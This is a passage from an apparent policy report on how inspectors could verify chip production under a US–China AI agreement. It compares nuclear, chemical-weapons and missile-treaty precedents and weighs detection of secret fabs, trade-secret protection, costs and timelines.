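The answer also depends on what counts as a "frontier" chip. McGuire wrote in late 2025 that China's best AI chip had about 20 per cent of the processing power of the best American one, and that company plans implied this would fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027. By that standard, even SMIC's declared fabs don't make frontier chips. A secret project could still use more of the weaker chips, though it would need more electricity and networking. An agreement that covers Ascend chips therefore needs to account for their hidden production, whether or not they match Nvidia's.

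### How inspectors learned of secret nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors have found it easier to check declared plants than to discover secret ones. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, its standard inspection system. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under those safeguards, and the inspections, which were not designed to look for secret sites, did not reveal them.

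The agency later investigated undeclared facilities in four states, and its normal inspection process did not provide the main lead in any of them. It learned of the sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from national intelligence services, and the tip about Syria's secret reactor came only after Israel had bombed it. The fourth state, Iraq, was a special case because the UN Security Council had given inspectors much wider powers after the Gulf War.

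Four states are a small sample, and almost all the evidence comes from before those states had accepted stronger inspection rules. The evidence still suggests that inspectors at declared fabs would be unlikely to find a secret one by themselves. They would depend on tips from governments, which might withhold a tip to protect a spy or offer a false one to embarrass a rival.

Routine inspections can still provide clues. In North Korea, the IAEA's first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Under an AI agreement, a missing scanner or an unexplained shipment of wafers could similarly point to a secret production line. Inspectors would not learn from this where the line was, but intelligence agencies would know to look for one.

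Chip production would be harder to detect than uranium enrichment in one respect. Enrichment scatters tiny particles, and inspectors who wiped surfaces at three suspected sites in Iran found traces that the government struggled to explain. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Chemical traces might show that a building had made chips, but ordinary fabs leave similar traces. However, far fewer companies supply chipmakers than supply nuclear programmes, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing a suspicious purchase.

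### What challenge inspections would add

A challenge inspection lets inspectors follow up a tip at a place the host never declared. Satellite images can be ambiguous and intelligence documents can be forged, so a visit by an international team gives other governments better grounds to act.

The IAEA gained this power through Additional Protocols, agreements it created after Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon. They let inspectors ask to visit nearly any location, often with 24 hours' notice. Before that, inspectors could request "special inspections", but in practice only when they already had credible evidence of a violation. The agency did not carry one out in Syria even after the Israeli bombing.

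Inspectors could probably give a day's notice before visiting a secret fab and still catch a violation. Workers could remove wafers and masks in that time, but safely removing an immersion scanner takes much longer. Inspectors should therefore start with the scanners and compare their serial numbers with the register. A single unregistered scanner would prove a violation, even in a room with no wafers. Inspectors could also copy the scanner's log and seal any wafers they found, so that a laboratory could identify the dies.

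To find a hidden line in a declared fab, inspectors would also compare the rooms with the floor plans. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants during and after construction, using simple length measurements, satellite images and sometimes equipment that detects altered walls or underground rooms. A fab's owner would have to submit floor plans before the agreement took effect and report every later change.

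Inspections would need much shorter notice to catch a lawful fab that had switched to making forbidden chips. Its scanners and rooms would all be lawful, and staff could remove the forbidden masks and wafers within hours. Additional Protocols already let inspectors enter some parts of declared nuclear sites with two hours' notice. Permanent cameras at the scanners would be better still, because they would record the masks in use before an inspection was announced. States would have to negotiate separately how much of the rest of the fab inspectors could see.

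The two sides would also need to agree on a limit to the right to challenge. Baker found that inspection quotas in US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties ranged from 10 to 28 a year. If intelligence agencies had 20 equally suspicious sites and one contained a secret line, 10 inspections would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Better intelligence would improve the odds more than a slightly higher quota would.

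The parties would have to decide who can approve an inspection. Under the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve one. A smaller AI agreement could let either side demand a fixed number of inspections without a vote. That would prevent the host's allies from blocking a visit, but it would also let a rival demand one simply to disrupt production.

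A host could still refuse access. *The Closing Window* warns that states may be unwilling to open sensitive military sites even if they have nothing to hide there. Additional Protocols allow for this by letting a state that cannot provide access offer inspectors a nearby location instead. Inspectors might detect radioactive particles from there, since these can spread beyond a building, but they would learn little about a sealed cleanroom. An AI agreement would do better to set a deadline for access and treat continued refusal as a violation.

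The deadline would have to be short. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities. A hidden line that started 5,000 wafers a month, at a 30 per cent yield, could make another 60,000 accelerators for every month the parties argued about access.

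## How much could inspectors see without learning a fab's process secrets?

Much of the argument over access would be about trade secrets. Inspectors could count wafers, identify masks and test finished chips without seeing the machine settings that make a process work. It would be harder to keep them from learning the fab's yield, which they could calculate from almost any complete set of accounts, or who made the machines on the factory floor.

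### What a fab would protect

A recipe is the list of settings for one production step, such as temperature, gas flow and time. Engineers spend years adjusting hundreds of these, but inspectors don't need to know them. Other secrets are more closely related to what inspectors have to check.

| Secret | Why the fab guards it | Checks that would touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and tool settings | A rival could use them to improve its own process | None directly, but an inspector beside a machine might read them on its screen |
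| Yield | Customers could bargain over prices, and rivals could see how well the process works | Counts of wafers, rejects and certificates |
| Customers' designs | Contracts require the fab to keep them confidential | Mask checks, and comparisons of chips with layouts |
| Customers' names and orders | Rivals could approach the customers | Lot histories and shipping records |
| Suppliers of machines, parts and materials | Foreign governments could cut off supplies | The scanner register, purchase records and visits to the factory floor |

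The United States asked chipmakers for some of this information during a worldwide chip shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) covered each company's processes, stocks, spare capacity and changes in equipment purchases. Companies also had to name the three largest customers for each product and estimate their shares of its sales. They could mark their answers as confidential. The published questions did not cover yields or recipes.

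Answering the US chip survey was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry, against companies that did not respond (The Japan Times (2021)). More than 30 companies sent data but withheld what they considered sensitive (Zhu (2021), *Companies respond to US chip survey but withhold key data*). Samsung disclosed nothing about its customers, citing its contracts (BNN Bloomberg). TSMC told reporters that it had given no detailed client information (NDTV), and eeNews Analog reported that TSMC had probably answered with totals. eeNews Analog also quoted a source who feared that a leak would make it "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another".

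These companies were withholding customer data from a friendly government that had promised confidentiality. Inspectors would need the same data to check a claim that a batch of wafers held phone chips. Even under a treaty, companies would want to give only totals, which would not reveal a few hundred diverted wafers.

Chinese state media called TSMC's compliance a "surrender" to US hegemony, according to SemiWiki. After that, Beijing would find it awkward to let SMIC tell American inspectors more than TSMC had told the Commerce Department.

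### SMIC and the risk of new sanctions

TSMC mainly has to protect its secrets from rivals and customers, but SMIC also has to protect its own from the US government. An inspector on the factory floor would see the makers' names and serial numbers on the machines, and could notice which spare parts keep them running. The inspector might find a foreign machine in a building that US rules bar from receiving it, or a production step that depends on a single foreign supplier. American officials could use either discovery to decide what to restrict next.

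SMIC would therefore have a reason to refuse inspections even if it had declared every AI chip it made, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of cheating.

Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off. A state has to reveal information to show that it is complying, but believes that doing so makes it less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

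Baker is more optimistic, because states have accepted serious disclosures before. Nearly all states agreed to reveal where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. But the two superpowers gave up similar information. Fab inspections would be less balanced, because the United States could use what it learned about SMIC's suppliers against the company within weeks, while China has far less power to cut off American fabs.

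It would be safer to keep process secrets from officials than to rely on an agreement not to use inspection findings for export controls. Officials could not forget what they had read, and they could claim to have learned it elsewhere.

Inspectors might be able to account for scanners using a computer that both sides control. ASML and Nikon would enter the serial numbers of all the scanners they had sold to Chinese buyers. Inspectors would enter the numbers they found at declared plants, using a reader that didn't display them. The computer would report only how many of the sold scanners were missing and how many of those found were not on the sellers' lists. If both counts were zero, nobody outside China would learn which fab had which scanner.

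Inspectors would lose a useful clue, because they would no longer know when a scanner sold to one fab was in another. The United States would also have to tolerate past breaches of its export rules, since the computer would hide them. Members of Congress who want stricter controls would probably object.

### Managed access at chemical plants

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out detailed rules for managed access.

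The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. Inspectors may have to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, the host may allow only individual inspectors into part of a site. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

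In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This rule puts the burden of proof on the host, as the INF Treaty did, and a fab agreement should copy it.

The convention's timetable would be too slow for a fab. The host can receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, but it then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which could give it five days to prepare. Inspectors can search goods vehicles leaving the site during the wait, but not people or their private cars. This exemption may be tolerable at a chemical plant, where the evidence often includes large tanks and pipes, but at a fab an employee could drive away with a full set of forbidden masks.

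These rules have also rarely been tested in serious disputes. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power protected the violator. An agreement between the United States and China would have to work when the suspected violator was itself a great power.

### Short visits to centrifuge halls

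Gas centrifuge plants are a closer precedent because inspectors visit them regularly and the machines are secret. The centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for nuclear fuel, and pipes connect them in groups called cascades. A plant can make bomb material instead if its piping is changed. Inspectors need to see the pipes, but a close look at the centrifuges could help a commercial rival or a country that wants nuclear weapons.

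Inspectors were refused entry when they first asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. An IAEA participant recalls in PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants* that inspectors who stayed outside could give no assurance about diversion or higher enrichment. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade.

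The Hexapartite Safeguards Project finally produced one in the early 1980s. Its members were the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, along with the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Laughter 2009, *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*). Even close partners found it difficult. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment programme, but by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal for the plant at Almelo.

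American laboratories contributed a survey of inspection options for a plant planned in Ohio. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures. They found 84 relevant and practicable and grouped them into ten strategies. The most intrusive would have inspectors carry radiation detectors into the cascade hall every week or month, while the least intrusive would rely on readings taken from the roof or through openings in the walls.

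The team rejected having a plant employee carry a camera around under an inspector's direction from outside, because the operator would control the camera and could film the wrong place. It accepted fixed cameras because inspectors could check each camera's position and field of view. Fab inspectors should be equally wary of any sensor that the host's technicians can move.

The project settled on unannounced visits. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) reports that inspectors typically make 4 to 14 a year and ask to enter the hall within two hours. They compare the pipes with reference photographs, which are kept at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. They can also measure the pipes with radiation detectors and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium.

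Enrichment plants generally keep video cameras out of the cascade halls. They also seldom let inspectors take samples from the cascades, although the IAEA's inspection criteria provide for it. IAEA guidance suggests fixed routes that show inspectors the piping but not the centrifuges, with covers used only where limiting access would not be enough. Durst and colleagues warn that if a plant conceals too much, inspectors may be unable to meet their objectives, and the matter could go to the IAEA's governing board.

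This arrangement works partly because detectors can measure radiation from highly enriched uranium through a pipe, which lets inspectors check the product without looking inside a centrifuge. Chips give off no such signal, so fab inspectors would need better access to masks, wafer codes and finished chips.

### Applying these rules to a fab

IAEA rules let a state draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors measure what crosses the boundary and don't examine the process inside. A fab could draw one around everything between the first machine and wafer test, except the scanners, where inspectors need to identify the masks. Inspectors would not see most of the processing, including any machine that altered wafers without using a mask, and would have to rely on sample chips to find those changes.

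A fixed route could run from the wafer dock past the scanners to wafer test. This would keep most of the machines out of inspectors' sight, but the host could put an undeclared line in a room off the route. Opening closed rooms at random, an idea borrowed from the chemical rules, would reduce this risk. If a fab had 40 closed rooms and inspectors opened four at random on each visit, they would have a 10 per cent chance per visit of finding one hidden line. The chance would be 34 per cent over four visits a year and 77 per cent over 14. These figures assume that the line stays in one room, which is reasonable for scanners but not for masks or wafers.

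Covering the machines' screens would hide the recipes with little loss to the inspection, provided cameras could still read the wafer codes and mask numbers. Covering whole machines would weaken the inspection much more, because an inspector could not tell a registered scanner from an unregistered one. Any such cover should leave an opening for a tag that the inspectors attached themselves. SMIC could then hide a maker's name or a grey-market part, and inspectors could still identify the machine.

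Sealed sensors could monitor areas that inspectors may not enter. Durst and colleagues expected the IAEA to make more use of "go/no-go" monitors, which show only whether highly enriched uranium is present. At a fab, a total count of exposures would reveal little about production methods, but it would also hide small diversions. A better sensor would count exceptions that should never occur, such as wafers with unlisted codes and masks not in the register.

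Inspectors would then have only a number, so they could not look for suspicious patterns that the sensor's designers had not thought of. To partly make up for this, the fab could store the full recordings in a box with two seals, like the photographs at enrichment plants, which the two sides would open together after an alarm.

### A computer that answers yes or no

Comparing a chip with its registered layout normally exposes the design, but a jointly controlled computer could avoid this. The host would load the layout, a laboratory would load images of a sample chip, and a program that both sides had examined would compare them. The computer would output only "match" or "no match", and both sides would then watch its storage being destroyed.

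Harack and colleagues propose a similar but larger system, in which several states verify a data centre that can run calculations on private data. They think checking AI training this way could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Comparing layouts would be easier in one respect, because the computer would not have to be connected to anything or be as fast as an AI cluster. The two sides could buy several ordinary computers, choose one at random to use, and take the others apart for inspection.

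A strict yes-or-no answer would not work with current microscopes. The 2023 trial on a 28 nm chip produced 360 false alarms in about one square millimetre, so the computer would reject every unaltered accelerator. The parties could let it ignore a certain number of differences, but a host could then hide a small change among them. A better option would be to let the computer release tiny pictures of the places it could not resolve. Inspectors would see a few circuits at a time, and the host would have to accept disclosing some of its design.

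Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors may ask as many questions as they like. An inspector could find a fab's yield to within one percentage point with seven questions, each asking whether it is above a percentage the inspector chooses, since each answer halves the remaining range. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

The laboratory could follow the chemical precedent and report only whether each sample matched. This would protect details such as the thickness and composition of the layers, though competitors already study these in chips they buy. But inspectors could not report a suspicious feature that nobody had listed beforehand.

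Half-finished wafers are more sensitive than finished chips because they can show the order of the production steps, so a host might allow only finished chips to leave for the laboratory. Inspectors could still find altered circuits in these, but only after the fab had made the whole batch. The agreement should also set a minimum number of samples a year, because experience at enrichment plants suggests that operators may rarely honour a general right to take samples.

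### Yield as a secret and as evidence

Inspectors can't avoid learning the yield if they know both how many wafers a fab finished and how many chips came out. In the earlier example, a line finishes 5,000 wafers a month with 80 dies each, and the key station issues 58,100 certificates for two-die chips. Those chips contain 116,200 dies, or 29 per cent of the 400,000 on the wafers. The true yield was 30 per cent, so anyone with these two totals could estimate it to within one percentage point without seeing any test results.

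Vague or delayed figures would not solve the problem. If the host reported its yield only within a five-point band, inspectors' estimate of its output would be uncertain by 10,000 accelerators a month. The host could instead reveal exact figures a year late, when they would be less useful to rivals, but by then it could have hidden 120,000 accelerators by misstating its yield by five points.

The parties could have the joint computer do the accounting. Cameras would send it the number of finished wafers, a sealed counter at the crusher would send the number of rejected dies, and the packaging plant would send the number of good dies it had used or stored. The computer would check that the figures added up and report only the size of any gap. To keep the yield secret, the fab would also have to prevent its inspectors from counting accelerator wafers themselves, by sending out accelerator and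 phone wafers mixed together in identical closed carriers.

This would keep the yield secret, but everyone would have to trust a single system. If the host found a way to feed it false numbers, no inspector would have a separate wafer count that might expose the fraud. Outside analysts couldn't check the figures against independent estimates either.

It would probably be wiser to let a few inspectors learn the accelerator yields and to guard the figures closely. The inspectors could examine the records in a sealed room at the plant and report only whether the accounts balanced. The fab would lose some secrecy, but people could still investigate a number that looked wrong. Yields for phone chips and other lawful products could stay secret as long as inspectors had good evidence of what was on each wafer.

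### Choosing the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the requesting state and the inspected state from a challenge inspection team. If a fab agreement adopted the same rule, a team inspecting SMIC at the United States' request, or Intel at China's, would include no American or Chinese nationals.

Bilateral treaties, however, have usually relied on the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties used their own inspectors in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4 per cent of cases. The parties' own inspectors are easier to organise, and their governments are more likely to trust them. But an institution's findings are harder to dismiss as political, and institutions have used remote monitoring eight or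 nine times as often as the parties have, which would suit a fab that wanted few visitors.

Qualified inspectors from neutral states would be hard to find. Much of the world's experience with advanced fabs is in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and the Netherlands has the leading scanner maker. SMIC would worry that inspectors from these places might help enforce export controls or assist a competitor. Engineers from other countries could read wafer codes and check seals after some training, but they might not notice an unusual machine or a false explanation, so the parties would be somewhat less confident in the result.

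Hosts would also want to reject particular inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, each state receives the proposed inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications, and has 30 days to say whether it accepts them. A host could abuse this by rejecting everyone who knows how to run a fab. An agreement could prevent that by requiring each state to accept a minimum number of experienced process engineers.

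Pay may limit recruitment too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fab inspectors would need different skills from those engineers, so this comparison probably exaggerates the gap. A bigger concern is that former inspectors could join a rival chipmaker, especially if their employment were limited to seven years, as it is at the chemical weapons inspectorate. Banning such moves for several years would protect the fabs but make recruitment harder.

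Inspectors would also have a legal duty of confidentiality. Britain's agreement with the IAEA (UK Government, 2024) refers to the need to "take every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. Such a duty is a sensible minimum, but it does little to help a company once a recipe or supplier list has leaked.

### Chinese inspectors at TSMC, Intel and Samsung

China would almost certainly demand access to the fabs that make American accelerators in return for opening SMIC. Under the same rules, a Chinese engineer could learn much more about manufacturing at TSMC than an American could at SMIC, because TSMC's processes are well ahead, but the American would learn more about foreign suppliers. TSMC would therefore care most about covering screens and process details, and SMIC about covering its suppliers' names.

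TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would be the most important for China to inspect and politically the most difficult. Beijing claims Taiwan, and Taipei would probably regard inspectors sent by Beijing as a security threat. Washington could not grant access on Taiwan's behalf. Inspecting Samsung's Korean fabs would require South Korea's consent, and in 2021 Korean companies negotiated over how much data to give even the United States. Washington could permit inspections at Intel's American plants, but US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so inspectors might need an exemption.

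International staff could inspect all these fabs under the same rules, while Chinese and American officials watched the sample tests and the installation of keys. China would then have to trust these inspectors to count wafers at TSMC, and the United States would have to trust them at SMIC. Each government could examine the instruments beforehand and propose some of the staff, subject to the other's approval.

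Alternatively, the parties could keep all foreign inspectors out of the fabs and check only packaging plants and finished chips. This would protect process secrets best, but inspectors would not see the wafer count or the mask records. If TSMC refused to open its fabs, China could insist on the same exemption for SMIC, and the United States would lose its best chance of finding dies that never reached a declared packaging plant.

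## What would fab inspections cost, and how soon could they work?

Fab inspections would probably cost a small fraction of what the chips sell for, provided they did not stop production. Delay is a bigger problem than cost. Inspectors could reach the fabs within a year of an agreement, but new security features would take at least two years to appear in finished chips, and the host state would go on making chips without them in the meantime.

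### An early estimate

In 2023 Baker compared the cost of inspecting AI chips with that of the IAEA's nuclear inspections. The comparison covers the number of inspections, the number of items inspectors examine and the economic output lost while they work, but it does not give a total in dollars.

The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which hold advanced AI chips, and notes that leading chipmakers each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. That many inspections would allow nearly three visits a year to each site, even if there were 1,000 sites.

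IAEA inspectors also checked 25,000 seals a year and, by Baker's estimate, another 140,000 items during stocktakes. For AI, Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, deliberately far more than existed. Inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation involving 10,000 chips, or 58,000 a year for one involving 100,000.

The real number of chips is still much smaller than 2.5 billion. Epoch AI's worldwide data cover 20.2 million chips. The table applies Baker's formula to those 20.2 million chips and to the 1.5 million Ascend chips forecast for 2026, assuming one round of checks a year.

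| Chips in the pool | Sample if a violation takes 100,000 chips | Sample if it takes 10,000 | Sample if it takes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion (Baker's assumption) | 58,000 | 580,000 | 5.8 million |
| 20.2 million (Epoch AI's data) | 464 | 4,650 | 46,500 |
| 1.5 million (Ascend forecast for 2026) | 34 | 345 | 3,450 |

A sample of 4,650 from 20.2 million chips is less than 3 per cent of the number of items the IAEA checks. But inspectors would need a larger sample if a violation took fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a violation that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, and the sample would have to be nine times as large.

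Baker's estimate of lost output is less favourable. Nuclear power accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the world economy, so if inspections shut each plant for two days a year, they would cost 0.002 per cent of world output. For AI, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, giving a loss of 0.006 per cent. That figure also assumes that AI chips produce all of the world's output. If they produced 2 per cent of it, the loss would be about 0.0001 per cent.

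These calculations mostly concern chips in data centres. For fabs, Baker assumed that inspectors could check production without interrupting it, and warned that costs could otherwise be much higher.

### The price of a permanent team

The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification is roughly €150 million a year, or a little over €200,000 for each of the 700 or so plants in Baker's comparison. A permanent team at a fab would cost far more per site. A team of 30, the most the INF Treaty allowed at a missile plant, would cost $2.4 million to $3.9 million a year in salaries if its members were paid like nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors.

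Teams at ten fabs, packaging plants and memory plants would cost up to $39 million. Even if travel, housing, instruments and office staff tripled that, the total would be about 1 per cent of the $12 billion that Huawei reportedly expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. Inspectors would also destroy some chips, and a sample of 345 at $20,000 each would add $7 million a year. Equipping a laboratory with 100 electron microscopes might cost $100 million if each cost $1 million.

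Stopping a fab would cost much more than any of this. The line in the earlier examples makes about 2,000 accelerators a day, which would sell for $40 million at the same price of $20,000 each. One lost day would cost as much as a year's pay for inspectors at all ten sites. An eight-day dispute like the one at Votkinsk would hold up $320 million of sales, though the company might recover most of that later. Spare instruments and sealed storage that help avoid a stoppage would be well worth their cost.

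### What could start first

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce each verification method. Their "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

| Measure | Time needed | Technical feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits at fabs | Under 1 year | High |
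| A secure identity for each chip | 1 to 3 years | High |
| Tracking of materials and components | 1 to 3 years | Medium |
| Operating licences added to existing chips through firmware | 1 to 3 years | Medium |
| A protected area on the chip for approved code | 1 to 4 years | Medium |
| FlexHEG devices (secure processors beside the chip) | 2 to 5 years | Medium |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume that governments worldwide respond as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The figures also exclude the time needed to negotiate an agreement and bring it into force.

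Arms control history suggests that fab inspectors could meet the estimated schedule but could easily fall behind it. American inspectors reached Votkinsk about seven months after the INF Treaty was signed, but their X-ray scanner was not in use until March 1990. START took more than three years from signature to enter into force. A fab agreement could have people at the gates and cameras at the lithography scanners in its first year, while the two sides were still arguing about how to test sample chips.

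New features on the chip would take longer because every change has to go through design and production. Suppose engineers need 18 months to design and test an accelerator with the agreed features, the mask shop needs two months, and the fab and packaging plant need five. The first chips would appear after 25 months, close to Scher and Thiergart's estimate of at least two years for chips with better security. If the first chips had a flaw in the silicon, a corrected set of masks and another production run would add at least seven months.

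Retrofitting existing chips could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think a secure processor that reports a chip's location might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. But inspectors would first have to find the chips.

### The chips that already exist

Chips made before the features are ready will lack them, and their number will keep growing during the wait. A simple model shows by how much. If a country's total computing power grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires old chips, then t years after the first compliant chips appear, their share of the total is

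1 − 1/gᵗ

The table assumes that computing power doubles every year (g = 2) and that compliant chips arrive two years after the agreement. It sets the total at the start to 100.

| Years after the agreement | Total computing power | Without the features | With the features | Share with the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
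| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 75% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 400 | 2,800 | 88% |

In this example, compliant chips provide most of the computing power soon after the third year. If growth were 50 per cent a year instead, they would take about 1.7 years to provide half of it, rather than one year. A cap on production would slow the changeover further.

A high share can also be misleading. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The older chips' computing power quadruples before the first compliant chip arrives, and it is still there in year five. A country that hid 2 per cent of 1 million older chips would have 20,000 hidden chips, twice the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation. These chips would take several years to wear out or become obsolete.

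The older chips would therefore need cameras and inspectors at data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post about Scher and Thiergart's work, such inspections could start almost immediately with current technology. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. States would then update the register at least every 90 days.

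*The Closing Window* judges new production much easier to track than chips already sold, and warns that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. A long public negotiation would give them time to do so. Inspectors could reduce this risk by starting to count new chips before the rest of the agreement is ready, since they can count chips that have no security features.

### What a state could make after expelling inspectors

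A state could also break the agreement openly, in a breakout, by expelling the inspectors and trying to build the forbidden AI system before other states can stop it. At the rate forecast for 2026, China would make about 125,000 Ascend chips a month, so it could pass the upper end of Baker's range in less than four weeks.

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its executive council limit annual production so that states do not build up excess capacity for a breakout. States could still replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. How much a cap would help depends on what happens to the spare machines. The table compares a fab industry that can make 1.5 million chips a year with one capped at 300,000, and assumes that a new wafer takes four months to become a finished chip.

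| | No cap | Cap, with spare machines kept | Cap, with spare machines removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in the three years before breakout | 4.5 million | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Chips made in the six months after it | 750,000 | 350,000 | 150,000 |

If the state keeps its spare machines, it makes 25,000 chips a month for four months and then returns to 125,000 a month. Phone-chip fabs could also switch to making accelerators, so capping only AI chips would leave a lot of breakout capacity. The draft partly deals with this by requiring the executive council's consensus for any transfer of machines that make AI chips. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

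In every case, the state would already have more chips than it could make in the next six months. The cap would help mainly by keeping that stock small. Chips that needed regular licence renewals would also help, because they would stop working some time after the inspectors left.

Scher and colleagues considered going further, by shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much more time to respond. But they think inspectors can track chips and check how they are used, so they decided the extra time was not clearly worth losing all the useful work the chips do.

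The halt at fabs that inspectors cannot monitor is meant to discourage delay, because the host would lose production for each month it stalled. Without the halt, China could argue about access for three months while it kept producing. It would then have 375,000 untracked chips, and inspectors might never find them all.

### Would such terms prevent an agreement?

Strict terms could easily keep states from signing. China is building its own chip industry so that other countries cannot cut off its supply, and a production halt would give an international body that power. A cap could also lock in the two sides' relative positions. Huawei's output in 2026 has less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, so cutting both by the same percentage would leave the United States far ahead. Equal caps would remove that lead, and it would be very hard to persuade Washington to accept them.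 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first system, for example, covered only research reactors. Changes the IAEA could make by majority vote came years sooner than those national parliaments had to ratify. Scher and colleagues also propose working in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

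The cap would be easier to postpone than the halt. States could start with declarations, inspectors and the halt, and give the governing body the power to set a cap later without a new treaty, though each year without a cap would add to the stock of chips available for a breakout. Postponing the halt would be riskier, because inspectors cannot go back and count chips that left a fab unrecorded.

### How far governments have gone

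By early December 2026, governments were discussing AI risks but, as far as public statements show, not the monitoring of chip production. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither mentions chip production. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

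Neither of the AI commitments that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November requires anyone to count chips. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

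Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position might allow a treaty between the two countries alone. But BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting, which would give SMIC another reason to hide its suppliers' names from American inspectors.

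Other governments have gone further. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Dutch government's role is useful because it controls ASML's export licences and could help build a register of scanners. But the main proposal concerns AI systems, not chip factories, and no government appears to have announced even a trial of inspections at another country's fabs.
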